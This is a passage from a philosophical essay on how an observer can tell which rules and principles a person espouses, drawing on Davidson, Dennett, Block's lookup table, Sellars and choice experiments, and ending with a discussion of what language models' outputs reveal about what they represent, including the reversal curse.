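Davidson's answer was the principle of charity. As Gauker sets out the method, an interpreter in a strange country notes the circumstances in which people hold a sentence true and assumes that they are generally right. If German speakers hold "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby, she supposes that the sentence is true when it is raining nearby. She then looks for a theory of the whole language that preserves as many of these guesses as possible, dropping a few where keeping them would make the theory too complicated.

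Charity favours interpreting the woman who answers 125 as meaning plus, because on that interpretation she is right, and on the other she has suddenly gone wrong. It doesn't help with the sums below 57, since she was right about those on both interpretations. Charity can also be overdone. When the gambler says that black is due, an interpreter could make him right by taking "due" to mean "has not come up lately", but then he would have no reason to put his rent on black. Davidson meant charity to apply to a person's words, beliefs and actions together, and attributing an error sometimes makes better sense of the whole than attributing none. He also accepted that more than one interpretation could fit everything, and compared this to giving the same temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius.

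In "Real Patterns" (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern in some data is real if it allows a description shorter than a full copy of the data. A record of a cyclist's 200 turns, for example, might have a 1 for each turn at which she signalled and a 0 for each of the others, so a full copy has 200 digits. If she signalled at all but six, an observer can write "she signals" and list the exceptions. Eight binary digits are enough to identify any one turn, so the list takes 48. If she had tossed a coin at each turn to decide whether to signal, there would be about 100 exceptions, and listing them would take about 800 digits, more than copying the record.

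Unlike the dispositional account that Kripke criticised, the test allows for error, because a pattern with six exceptions is still a pattern. It also counts against the wet-Thursday principle if the extra clause takes longer to state than the single exception it removes. But Dennett accepted that two people could find different patterns in the same conduct, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no fact about which of them had found the person's real beliefs. This is harder to accept in the driver's case, because he seems either to think that he may pass Mill Lane in the rain or not to think so.

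The length of a description also depends on the language. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. In English, "grue" needs a date in its definition and "green" doesn't. If a language instead had basic words for "grue" and for its reverse, blue before the date and green afterwards, its definition of "green" would need the date.

David Lewis, in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), held that some properties, such as green, are more natural than others, whatever language people speak, because the things that have them really are alike. On his view, plus is easier to intend than quus because adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas "quadding is worse by a disjunction". Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness can cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Another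 objection is that the woman knows what she means by "plus" without working out which function is most natural. This is a problem for an account of her own knowledge, but hardly for an observer, who has to work out what she means anyway.

A preference for natural rules can mislead an observer, because people sometimes espouse unnatural ones. Someone who didn't know tennis scoring and heard an umpire call 15 and then 30 would expect 45 next, but the umpire calls 40, and the players all think 40 is correct.

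The observer can test for a crooked rule by trying a case where it makes a difference. If she asks the woman for 68 + 57 and hears 125, she can rule out quus as a description of how the woman will go on, unless the woman made a mistake. The answer doesn't rule out a function that differs from addition from 1,000 onwards, and no series of questions will rule out every such function. But she can test the ones she has some reason to suspect. In the doctor's case, she can see what happens when the sister takes a day off, the consultant goes on leave, or the hospital withdraws its policy.

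### How far the evidence moves the odds

In an invented example, an observer considers two explanations of why a doctor washes her hands. The first is that she thinks one ought to protect patients from infection, and the second is that she is afraid of the ward sister. Before watching her, the observer thinks the two are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1.

She watches the doctor see 20 patients while the sister is on the ward. Both explanations give a probability of 0.95 that the doctor will wash before each patient. The doctor washes all 20 times, and the odds are still 1 to 1. Two hundred more visits of the same kind would not change the odds.

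Then the observer watches, unseen, while the doctor sees five patients on the sister's day off. The first explanation now gives each wash a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.3. The trials are independent, which means that, on either explanation, what she does at one bed doesn't alter the probabilities at the next. Each wash multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3, which is 3. If she washes all five times, the result is

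1 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243,

or 243 to 1 in favour of her concern for patients.

A missed wash has a probability of 0.1 on the first explanation and 0.7 on the second, so it divides the odds in favour of the first by 7. With four washes out of five, the odds are 81/7, or about 11.6 to 1. With three out of five, they are 27/49, which slightly favours fear of the sister.

If the observer had initially thought fear was ten times as likely, her odds after five washes out of five would have been about 24 to 1. Starting odds matter most when the evidence fits the competing hypotheses equally well. Plus and quus give the same probability to every answer below 57, so anyone who prefers plus after hearing only such answers must have preferred it to begin with. Charity, compactness and naturalness are reasons to start with that preference.

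Observations like these can easily fail to be independent. Suppose someone had put up a large notice about infection that morning, and the doctor was sure to wash at all five beds if she had read it and at none if she had not. The five washes would then count as only one piece of evidence, and if the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 applied to the set as a whole, the odds would be only 3 to 1.

The odds of 243 to 1 compare only two explanations. A third possibility is that the doctor doesn't think much about infection but believes that one ought to follow hospital policy. This explanation also gives each wash a probability of 0.9. If the three explanations start out equally likely, after five washes concern for patients and respect for policy each have a probability of just under one half, and fear of the sister has a probability of about 0.002. The odds favouring concern over fear are still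 243 to 1, but the observer would be wrong to feel confident that the doctor is concerned about her patients.

The calculation can also favour an explanation that is plainly false. Suppose the observer watches 100 visits without the sister, and the doctor washes at 60. Concern for patients, with its probability of 0.9, predicted about 90 washes, and fear predicted about 30. Each wash multiplies the odds of concern over fear by 3, and each omission divides them by 7, so the 100 visits leave odds of about 150,000 to 1 in favour of fear. Yet fear predicted only half the washes that took place. The doctor may think that one ought to wash before touching broken skin, and 60 of the patients may have had wounds. The observer can't tell this from the odds. She has to check separately whether the leading explanation predicted anything like what happened, and if it didn't, look for one that isn't on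 her list.

### Block's lookup table

All these tests compare explanations that predict different behaviour in at least one situation. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that would behave like an intelligent person in every test of a given length, but would contain nothing that Block would call intelligence.

Block imagines a machine that converses by looking up its replies. The number of conversations that two parties could type in an hour is very large but finite. A team of programmers picks out those in which one party's replies all make sense and records them on tape. To keep the replies in character, the programmers might choose what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the questioner replies, the machine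 looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence on show belongs to the programmers.

If Aunt Bertha accepts that thunder can be inferred from lightning, the machine will type that inference, and it will type an objection if the questioner grants the lightning but denies the thunder. It also has replies ready for questions nobody will ever ask, so it matches what she would say as well as what she does say. But its internal organisation is quite different from hers. Presumably, all of Aunt Bertha's remarks about thunder depend on one thing she learned, whereas a technician could change the machine's reply about thunder in one conversation and leave millions of others as they were. An observer at the keyboard could discover this only by luck.

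Michael Dummett argued that a robot that behaved just as a speaker does would have as much right as a human to be credited with knowing a language, however different its mechanism. Block agrees that a different mechanism doesn't by itself disqualify anyone. Martians who traded with us, wrote for our journals and made good films would be intelligent even if their psychology worked on other principles. He claims only that some ways of producing the right behaviour don't count as intelligent. In another of his examples, Jones seems brilliant at chess until we learn that he is playing two grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves against the other.

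The obvious objection is that the tape would be too large to build. Block roughly estimates 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and 100 sentences in an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition. If being intelligent *meant* being able to reply sensibly to anything, even an unbuildable machine with that ability would have to be intelligent.

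Interpretationists define a believer as a system whose behaviour makes the most sense when we ascribe beliefs to it. They can accept that this definition fails and still reject much of what Block's example suggests. Nobody can build Block's table, so an actual speaker who keeps up a long and unpredictable conversation must be producing her replies from something far more compact. Her behaviour is therefore good evidence that her inner organisation is compact, though it doesn't show which compact organisation she has. Interpretationists can also read the machine's replies as expressing its programmers' beliefs, just as we read a letter about thunder as expressing the writer's beliefs rather than the paper's. Davidson thought that a speaker's words must also have the right causal history with the things they are about, which the machine's words lack.

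A more direct reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. One possible flaw in that behaviour is that the machine can't remark on current events, such as a storm that has just broken outside. Block anticipated something like this objection. He argued that a body's senses can register only finitely many different sequences of stimuli in a given time, so programmers could in principle give a robot a recorded response to each, including those produced by a storm.

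The argument from size also depends on a demanding test. Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which Block describes as two hundred lines long, imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. Because "father" ranked above "everybody", anyone who typed "My father is afraid of everybody" got a question about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block suggests that a modest table combined with tricks like these might do as well as most people, who get bored in long tests and stop listening. Interpretationists who rely on compactness therefore need conversations long and varied enough to make such tricks fail.

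## Telling an espoused principle from a habit or an error

A small boy says "thank you" every time someone gives him a biscuit. He may think that people ought to thank each other, or he may only have learned that adults withhold the biscuit until he says it. His parents clearly think that people ought to, because they took the trouble to teach him. In ten years he will probably think so too, but he will still say "thank you" for biscuits, so an observer who only counted his thank-yous would miss any change.

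### How anyone learns a first rule

Sellars, in *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), describes an "obvious and devastating refutation" of the idea that learning to use a language is learning to obey the rules for its expressions. The idea is plausible, but he thought it could not be accepted as it stands. Obeying a rule in the full sense requires understanding it and acting because of it. A rule for the word "red" is a sentence about that word, so a child could obey it only if she already had a language for talking about English words. To learn the rules for that language she would need a third, and so on, so she could never start learning. Carroll's tortoise raises a similar regress, in which every rule becomes another premise.

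Children say "red" of red things partly because there is a rule about it, so they do more than conform to the rule, as the tourist did on the escalator when he stood where he did for unrelated reasons. Sellars therefore looked for behaviour that occurs because it fits a pattern, even though the creature need not have the pattern in mind, and called it pattern-governed behaviour. Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, explains it by reinforcement, which strengthens the tendency to follow the pattern and weakens the tendency to depart from it. Natural selection did something similar for the dances of bees. Parents, who have the pattern in mind, reinforce it on purpose, like those who praised their toddler for saying "green" to a leaf. The toddler only needs to prefer praise to correction for this to work.

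Learning produces patterns of behaviour even where there is no rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that pattern-governed behaviour includes bad habits. A man who once found a parking space while humming may keep humming in car parks, though nobody ever thought he ought to. Gauker (2025) complains that Sellars does not clearly explain the rule-governed moves on which his theory of meaning depends. The complaint is fair if we hope to recognise such a move from the response alone. Reinforcement produces both a child's use of "red" and the man's humming, but only the child's response was one that other people were trying to teach.

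### Rules of action and rules of criticism

Sellars distinguished rules of action, which specify what somebody should do, from rules of criticism, such as the principle that a clock ought to strike on the quarter hour. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dog owner accepts that dogs ought to come when their masters call. She can reason that her own dog will come only if she trains it, and that she therefore ought to train it. This takes her from a rule of criticism to a rule of action, which she can obey. If nobody ever took that step, dogs would conform to the rule of criticism only by accident.

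O'Shea traces the phrase "rule of criticism" to a 1969 essay, but reads Sellars's 1962 axiom as covering these rules too, including those that people accept without putting them into words. This makes the axiom harder to use as a test, because the most obvious regularity that the owner's principle produces is in the dog's behaviour. As with the toddler, the response is better evidence about the trainer than about the trainee. An observer who wants to know what the owner thinks would do better to watch whether she keeps training the dog, even in bad weather.

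Rules of criticism still apply to adults. A woman who hears a thump can decide to look in the next room, but she can't decide to believe there is a burglar in it. Sellars concluded that perceiving, inferring and willing are not actions, and that people don't do them by obeying rules of action. Perceiving, inferring and willing can still be correct or incorrect, just as it is correct to feel sorrow for a friend whose husband has died, although nobody can feel sorrow just by deciding to.

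He illustrates this with Jones and Smith. Jones says "All men are mortal, so no non-mortals are men". Smith reasons that if he is entitled to say that all men are mortal, he is also entitled to say that no non-mortals are men. He notes that he is entitled to the first statement and makes it, then concludes that he is entitled to the second and makes that too. Only Jones has inferred the second statement from the first, because Smith has worked out what he may say and then said it. An observer who took explicit use of a rule as the mark of espousing a principle of inference would choose Smith, who isn't making the inference.

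Jones must still be able to take over the trainer's job, which a well-trained beginner cannot do. On Sellars's account, language learners first conform to rules that they do not grasp. Later they can criticise other speakers and themselves, and even propose better rules. He thought that they gradually learn to talk about things and about words together, rather than about things first, so there is no particular age at which a child passes from habit to principle.

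### Why corrections count for more than first responses

In 1960 the psychologists Jean Berko and Roger Brown described a child who called his inflatable plastic fish a "fis". When an adult imitated him and asked whether it was his "fis", he kept saying no until the adult said "fish". Then he agreed that it was his "fis". His objections are better evidence of the principle he espoused than his pronunciation is, because he could hear a difference that he couldn't yet pronounce. They fit the principle that one ought to say "fish", even though he said "fis" himself.

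First responses depend on skill, attention and training as well as on what a person takes to be correct. Objections depend less on skill, and they show that the person treats something as a mistake, which regular behaviour alone does not show. The boy with the biscuit might say "thank you" out of habit for years. But if he tells his little sister that she forgot to say it, when no adult is in the room and he gains nothing by it, his habit does little to explain why he corrected her.

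Sellars thought that negative regularities, in which speakers avoid certain combinations, play by far the more important role in meaningful speech. A farmer who is disposed to say in all seriousness "It is raining and it is not raining" hasn't learned what "not" does, however reliably he says "it is raining" in the rain. But people can avoid a combination simply because it never occurs to them, so an observer learns more from one contradiction that a speaker takes back than from weeks without any.

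What prompts a correction matters. Koons and Sachs distinguish between states that only feedback from the environment corrects and states that people also correct by talking to one another. They connect Sellars with the psychologist Edward Tolman, who concluded from experiments with rats in mazes that animals find their way using a kind of internal map that they keep up to date. A rat that turns back at a new barrier has corrected its course, but we needn't suppose that it thinks it broke a rule. A cook who stops grabbing a hot handle has learned from the pan in much the same way. It is more telling if he says that all his pans are copper and takes it back when a guest mentions the steel one, even though the mistake had done him no harm.

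Retractions also show which statements depended on which, as with the two drivers at the traffic light. If the woman at the window learns that the flash came from a photographer across the road, and takes back "thunder" as well as "lightning", then she said "thunder" because she thought there had been lightning, and not just out of a habit of saying one word after the other.

Some people, however, will take back almost anything they are questioned about. A teacher asks two pupils "Are you sure?" after each of 20 answers, 10 right and 10 wrong. Both pupils change 9 of their wrong answers, but the first changes only 1 of her right answers, while the second changes 9 of his. He has learned to treat the question as a sign that his answer is wrong. If the teacher had questioned only the wrong answers, as teachers tend to, she could not have told the two pupils apart.

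### People who choose a rule and then break it

Experimenters can also ask people which rules they accept and compare their answers with their behaviour. They have usually done this with a problem from the French economist Maurice Allais, which the American statistician Leonard Savage discussed in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In Savage's version, a person chooses first between gambles 1 and 2, and then between gambles 3 and 4. The prizes depend on which of 100 numbered tickets the person draws, as follows.

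| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people choose gamble 1, because it makes them rich for certain, and gamble 4, because it offers a much bigger prize than gamble 3 for almost the same chance of winning. Under Savage's independence axiom, this combination is a mistake. The axiom says that if two gambles pay the same on some tickets, those tickets should not affect the choice between them. Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do gambles 3 and 4. With the last column covered up, the two choices are identical, so anyone who prefers 1 to 2 should prefer 3 to 4. Savage admitted that he too had at first preferred 1 and 4. When he set the problem out by ticket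 numbers, he changed his mind about gamble 4 and felt that he had corrected an error.

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) gave other people the same opportunity. In one study, 29 students chose between gambles of this sort, read arguments for and against the axiom, and then reconsidered. More than half violated the axiom at first. Most students kept their original choices after reading the arguments, and violations became no less common. By the standard of correction, the students who kept violating the axiom were not making an error, although some may not have understood the argument against their choices well enough to reject it.

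In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck showed participants several rules for choosing between lotteries, including independence and transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C), and asked which ones they wanted their own choices to follow. Participants had a reason to answer honestly, because the experimenters might use a rule they had selected to make a choice for them, with real money. They selected the standard axioms roughly 85 per cent of the time. Then they chose between lotteries themselves, and many broke rules they had just selected. The experimenters showed them each conflict and let them change their choices, give up the rule or leave things as they were. Participants left some conflicts unresolved, but they changed their choices to fit the rule far more often than they gave up the rule.

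The wish to resolve an inconsistency that an experimenter has pointed out could explain some of the revisions. It does not explain why participants changed their choices to fit the rule, since dropping the rule would have resolved the inconsistency too. The list also included control rules that conflicted with the standard ones, and participants selected these much less often, so they were not simply agreeing to whatever rule they saw.

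The two studies can both be right. A general rule can look obviously sensible to someone who hasn't thought of Allais's gambles, whereas the students in 1974 had the gambles in front of them when they read the argument. People may also espouse a weaker rule than the one they tick, such as that irrelevant tickets should make no difference unless they would take away a sure thing. To find out, an experimenter would need to show them several kinds of conflict and see which they regard as mistakes.

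### Lapses, and fallacies that people defend

L. Jonathan Cohen (1981), in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, argued that experiments could never show that ordinary adults reason by bad principles. He borrowed a distinction from linguistics between competence, the rules a speaker has mastered, and performance, what she actually says when tired or in a hurry. Cohen thought that our standards of good reasoning must rest on people's considered intuitions about particular arguments, and that psychologists must use the same intuitions to describe people's competence. The standard and the competence therefore have the same source and cannot conflict. When people do badly in an experiment, Cohen said, they have made a lapse or lack some specialised education, or the experimenter is judging them by the wrong standard.

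The psychologist Peter Wason's card problem is a good case for him. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides read A, K, 4 and 7. People have to say which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. In results that Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason brought together in 1970, only 5 of 128 people gave this answer, and 59 chose A and 4.

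In *The Elusive Thematic-Materials Effect in Wason's Selection Task*, Richard Griggs and James Cox (1982) gave students a rule they knew well, that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Each of four cards showed either what a person was drinking or how old they were, and 29 of 40 students correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. The students may have had a general grasp of "if" that versions of the task with vowels and numbers obscured, or they may only have known how to catch people breaking the law.

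The main objection is that people can accept a fallacy on reflection as well as commit it. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett published it in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (1980), a year before Cohen's paper, and Stich then pressed it against Cohen. They quote a nineteenth-century logic textbook whose author taught students the gambler's fallacy, that the longer a face of a die fails to come up, the nearer its appearance comes to certainty. He had presumably reflected on the matter, so his reasoning would meet a standard set by considered intuitions. Stich and Nisbett suggested that a person's principles also have to be tested against the judgement of people she regards as authorities.

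In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda as bright, outspoken and concerned about social justice, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second, which cannot be more likely than the first. The researchers then showed 58 other people an argument for each answer. One was that all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers, and the other was that Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller. Sixty-five per cent found the argument from resemblance more convincing.

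Cohen could say that these people took "likely" to mean something closer to "typical" and answered that question well. This may be true of many of them. But it can't be a general defence, because gamblers plainly do espouse bad principles, and we could never attribute a bad principle to anyone if we reinterpreted the question whenever people defended the wrong answer.

An observer can distinguish a lapse from a principle without settling which principles are rational. If she explains the mistake about Linda and the person says "Oh, of course", that suggests a lapse. If he understands the explanation and still defends his answer, that suggests a principle. This test is weaker when reflection changes people's minds, a problem neither side discussed much. Someone who has never thought about independent gambles may adopt Savage's axiom when he first sees it because it sounds plausible. His acceptance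 shows what he now takes to be correct, but it doesn't make his earlier choices mistakes by the standards he had at the time. Hesitation over those choices before anyone told him about the axiom would be better evidence that they were.

### Saying one thing and doing another

Unlike the landlord who preached about tax, some people mean what they say and still behave otherwise. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2010) describes Juliet, a philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that the races do not differ in intelligence. Yet when she looks around a new class, some students seem brighter to her than others, and the black students never do. If a black student says something clever, she is more surprised than she would be by the same remark from a white student.

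One response is to accept Juliet's avowal. Tamar Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, considers people who step nervously onto a glass walkway above the Grand Canyon although they believe it will hold them. She calls the automatic reaction an "alief" and keeps "belief" for the state that responds to evidence. On this view, Juliet believes that the races are equally intelligent, and her surprise is an alief, like the nervousness on the walkway. This account works best for reactions that last a few seconds, but Juliet's reactions affect how she treats people every day, and she may not notice them.

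The nineteenth-century Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain tied belief to what a person is prepared to act on. This criterion seems to favour Juliet's conduct over her words, but applying it requires us to decide which conduct counts, because she also acts on what she says. She argues for her stated view at dinner parties, where she may lose friends over it, and votes for policies that make sense only if that view is true.

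Schwitzgebel holds that believing something means having most of a large group of dispositions: to say it, act on it, draw conclusions from it and feel surprise when it appears to be false. Juliet has many of these dispositions and lacks many others, so she is in between believing and not believing, and no hidden fact would settle the matter. He had earlier defended the idea with less dramatic cases, such as a man who is slowly forgetting the name of someone he knew at college and can recall it only in some moods or with some prompts. It would be odd to insist that the man lost the belief at a particular moment.

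The answer "in between" is useful only if it comes with details, for example that Juliet will be fair on a committee with time to deliberate and less fair when she chooses which raised hand to call on. Without them, it can sound like a refusal to answer. People who judge her belief by what she says, or by what she does, would need the same details to predict her behaviour.

Whether someone espouses a principle can be clearer than whether she holds a belief. Suppose Juliet notices her surprise, is ashamed of it and starts marking essays with the names covered. She is treating her own reactions as faults and taking steps against them, as the dog's owner did with the dog. That is strong evidence that she espouses the principle that one ought to judge students alike, even while her belief about their intelligence remains in between. If a colleague proposes covering the names and she keeps finding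 reasons to put it off, that is evidence against her espousing the principle.

### Signs of espousal, and how they can mislead

Unprompted self-correction is a good sign that someone espouses a principle, particularly when it happens in private. But it can also become a habit. A former typist may keep fixing double spaces for years after she has stopped caring about them. One could check whether she still cares by asking if she minds them in someone else's letter.

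Criticising other people for breaking a principle is better evidence that someone espouses it when the critic gains nothing from the criticism. But a man may enjoy correcting people's grammar without caring about grammar, and a prefect who punishes others for running in the corridor may think only that *they* ought not to run. If he accepts the same criticism from a younger boy, he more likely thinks the rule applies to him too.

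People who espouse a principle usually apply it to cases they weren't trained on, but so do people with flexible habits. In Berko's 1958 study, most young children who saw a picture of an imaginary creature called a "wug", and then a picture of two of them, said "wugs". They could hardly have been repeating a word they had heard, but their answers don't show that they would have thought "two wug" was a mistake. Berko's result would be stronger evidence of a principle if the children also objected when a puppet said "two wug".

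An observer can tell the first of the teacher's two pupils from the second because only the first stands firm against a bad objection. Stubborn people stand firm against good objections too, so the observer needs to try both kinds. People often take trouble to avoid breaking a principle they espouse, as Juliet does when she covers the names, though someone afraid of a complaint might cover them too.

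Observers probably trust a stated reason more than any other sign. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but explained their choices by the knit, weave and sheerness. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly all of them denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it. A shopper may well espouse the principle that one ought to choose stockings with a good weave, and might apply it if the pairs were different, even though it wasn't why she chose that pair.

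## What language models' outputs show about what they represent

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. It gives each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. During pretraining, developers adjust the network's numerical weights until it predicts ordinary text well, often using trillions of words. To make an assistant, they usually train it further on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers.

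After "She saw the lightning and waited for the", a well-trained model assigns a very high probability to "thunder". Most of the people who wrote its training text accepted that thunder follows lightning, so the model would predict the word whether or not anything inside it represents lightning. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace much of the disagreement about such systems to researchers' unstated theories of meaning and representation. They also warn that training a model to predict tokens does not show that it only predicts tokens. Similarly, natural selection shaped bees to leave descendants, but "leaving descendants" is a poor description of what they do when they dance.

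### Which regularities a model can display

A text-only model has many statement-statement regularities, and many of them are not inferences. It follows "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" much as an actor follows one line with the next. Other steps, such as going from "P" and "if P, then Q" to "Q", work the same way whatever the subject. Models seem to have both kinds of regularity. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found in 2024 that models, like people, do better on Wason's card problem when the rule is realistic. Millière and Buckner also cite evidence that a model can have a general mechanism for syllogisms, which its knowledge of the world overrides when a valid conclusion is hard to believe.

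Many recent models print a series of reasoning steps before they answer. The answer may not depend on these steps, even though they look like the transitions an observer wants. In some studies, the validity of the steps was a poor guide to whether the answer was right, and models did better after training on steps that made no sense. To find out whether the answer depended on a step, an observer would have to change the step and see whether the answer changed.

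Models that accept images may show situation-statement regularities. A model that outputs "green" for photographs of leaves has so far done no more than the photocell. It would do more if it changed its answer about a shirt's colour when a user mentioned that the shirt was under a green lamp.

Text in a prompt can count as a situation when the output is about the text. If a user pastes in a letter and the model outputs "this letter is in French", the letter caused the output, and a letter in Danish would have led to a different output. But if the user types "there is lightning over the hill" and the model outputs a remark about thunder, lightning may have played no part, since the user could be writing a novel. At best the model is in the position of someone who hears about a storm from a friend over the telephone and infers that thunder is coming without observing the lightning herself.

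Text can also carry observations. Suppose a model receives "31 °C" once from a user who made it up and once from a thermometer that sends a reading every minute. The model may respond identically to both, but its outputs will rise and fall with the temperature only when the readings come from the thermometer. An observer therefore can't tell from the transcript alone whether the outputs show a situation-statement regularity about the weather, and has to find out where the prompt came from.

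Tools add regularities between a model's statements and situations, because software can carry out the commands that the model outputs. After a model outputs "I'll delete the duplicate files", for example, files may be deleted from a disk. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a Google system that joined a language model to a robotic arm, which could pick out a bag of crisps on request. Even without tools, a model can output "I'll answer in rhyme" and then a rhyming answer. As with the student who falls asleep in lectures, the announcement may only be a prediction. The doubt is greater for the model, because people who write "I'll answer in rhyme" generally go on to rhyme, so a system that predicted text well would do the same.

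### Meaning from text alone

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph, and a very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen a coconut, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Bender and Koller thought it would manage small talk but fail when the islander asked about something new, such as how to build a coconut catapult.

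Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that models now often answer such questions plausibly. Their version of the thought experiment has an octopus whose replies may never give it away. The islander takes the octopus's messages to be about coconuts, and Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the messages would be about coconuts if nobody interpreted them.

One response is that meaning doesn't depend on that sort of contact with things like coconuts. Yuzuki Arai and Sho Tsugawa (2024), in "Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?", apply inferentialism, Brandom's theory of meaning, to language models. On their reading, a model handles words by their roles in inference and by which words can replace which, without needing internal representations of things in the world. They also argue that people's ratings of the model's answers supply the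 norms, and that truth for such a system is a matter of consensus. They admit that a network's numerical calculations fit awkwardly with inferentialism.

This reading explains why an octopus could do so well, but it leaves out part of Brandom's theory, in which people also respond to what they see and act on what they conclude. Agreement among raters is a poor substitute for this contact with the world. If most raters shared the gambler's views on roulette, "black is due" would count as true for the model. Millière and Buckner also question whether correlations learned from text amount to inferential roles or only imitate them. An inferential role in Sellars's sense involves treating some steps as correct and others as mistakes, and assigning a high probability to "thunder" does not yet do either.

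Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, compares language models with city maps and scientific models, and thinks norms of appropriate use determine what they represent for their users. A tourist who uses a map of Lisbon to find his way round Brussels is misusing the map, which still represents Lisbon. The makers of a language model filter out insults and low-quality text, often judging quality by likeness to sources such as Wikipedia, and then train the model to behave as a helpful assistant. Ruyant concludes that the model represents a class of text its makers count as appropriate. On his view, if it continues "Venus is a" with "planet", the output represents an English word, not a kind of object. He also thinks that someone who talks to a chatbot takes part in a fiction, though the fiction can have real effects when people adopt the chatbot's words as their own.

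He argues partly that tokens are often fragments, such as "und", "es" and "ired", and that a piece of a word does not stand for a piece of anything in the world. That doesn't prove enough, because the letter "p" doesn't stand for part of a planet either, yet people who spell out "planet" can still be writing about planets. His main point is more persuasive, and it resembles what we found with the toddler, whose "green" was better evidence about her parents' principles than about her own. But he is asking what a model represents for its users. Unlike a map of Lisbon, a language model has internal states that change as someone asks it questions, and those states may represent things in another sense.

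### The reversal curse

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues tested models on a simple inference, such as from "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" to "The director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington." They invented the people and facts so that these could not have been in any model's earlier training data, then trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on them in many different wordings. The name always came first for some facts, and the description always came first for others.

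When the test questions kept the order used in training, the model gave exactly the right answer for 50 per cent of the name-first facts and about 97 per cent of the description-first ones. When the questions reversed the order, it got almost none right, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. The researchers called this failure the reversal curse and found signs of it in questions about real people too. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could identify Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son as Tom Cruise.

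People show milder versions of this. Most of us can recite the alphabet but are slow to say which letter comes before "q". Still, if someone could tell us every time that Barrington directed the film, but had no idea who directed it, we would wonder whether she believed what she was saying.

Berglund and colleagues noted that models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. The models' failure to reverse facts learned in training was therefore not simply due to lacking the step from "A is B" to "B is A". Training on a fact had instead given them a tendency to go from the name to the description, which they could not use as a premise for inferring the reverse.

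Later work supports this interpretation. Olga Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both its original and reversed word order, keeping names intact, and the models then did much better on reversed questions. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) confirmed that models often generalise more flexibly from information in a prompt than from the same information in training. They also improved generalisation from training by having a model draw conclusions from facts in a prompt and adding those conclusions to the training data.

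These remedies make the test harder to interpret for newer models. A model may answer a reversed question because it can use the fact flexibly, or because its training data contained the fact in both directions. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that failures on tests like this may come from representations that are present but complex and sensitive to context. This explanation could account for any failure unless researchers state in advance which contexts matter. They can do so here, because they can compare a model's answers when a fact is in the prompt with its answers when the same fact is in the training data.

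### Ruling out a table of answers

Block's machine looked up its replies on a tape. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks whether language models do something similar with patterns they have memorised. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't include 13 × 12, so the natural test is to give a model a problem unlike those in its training data.

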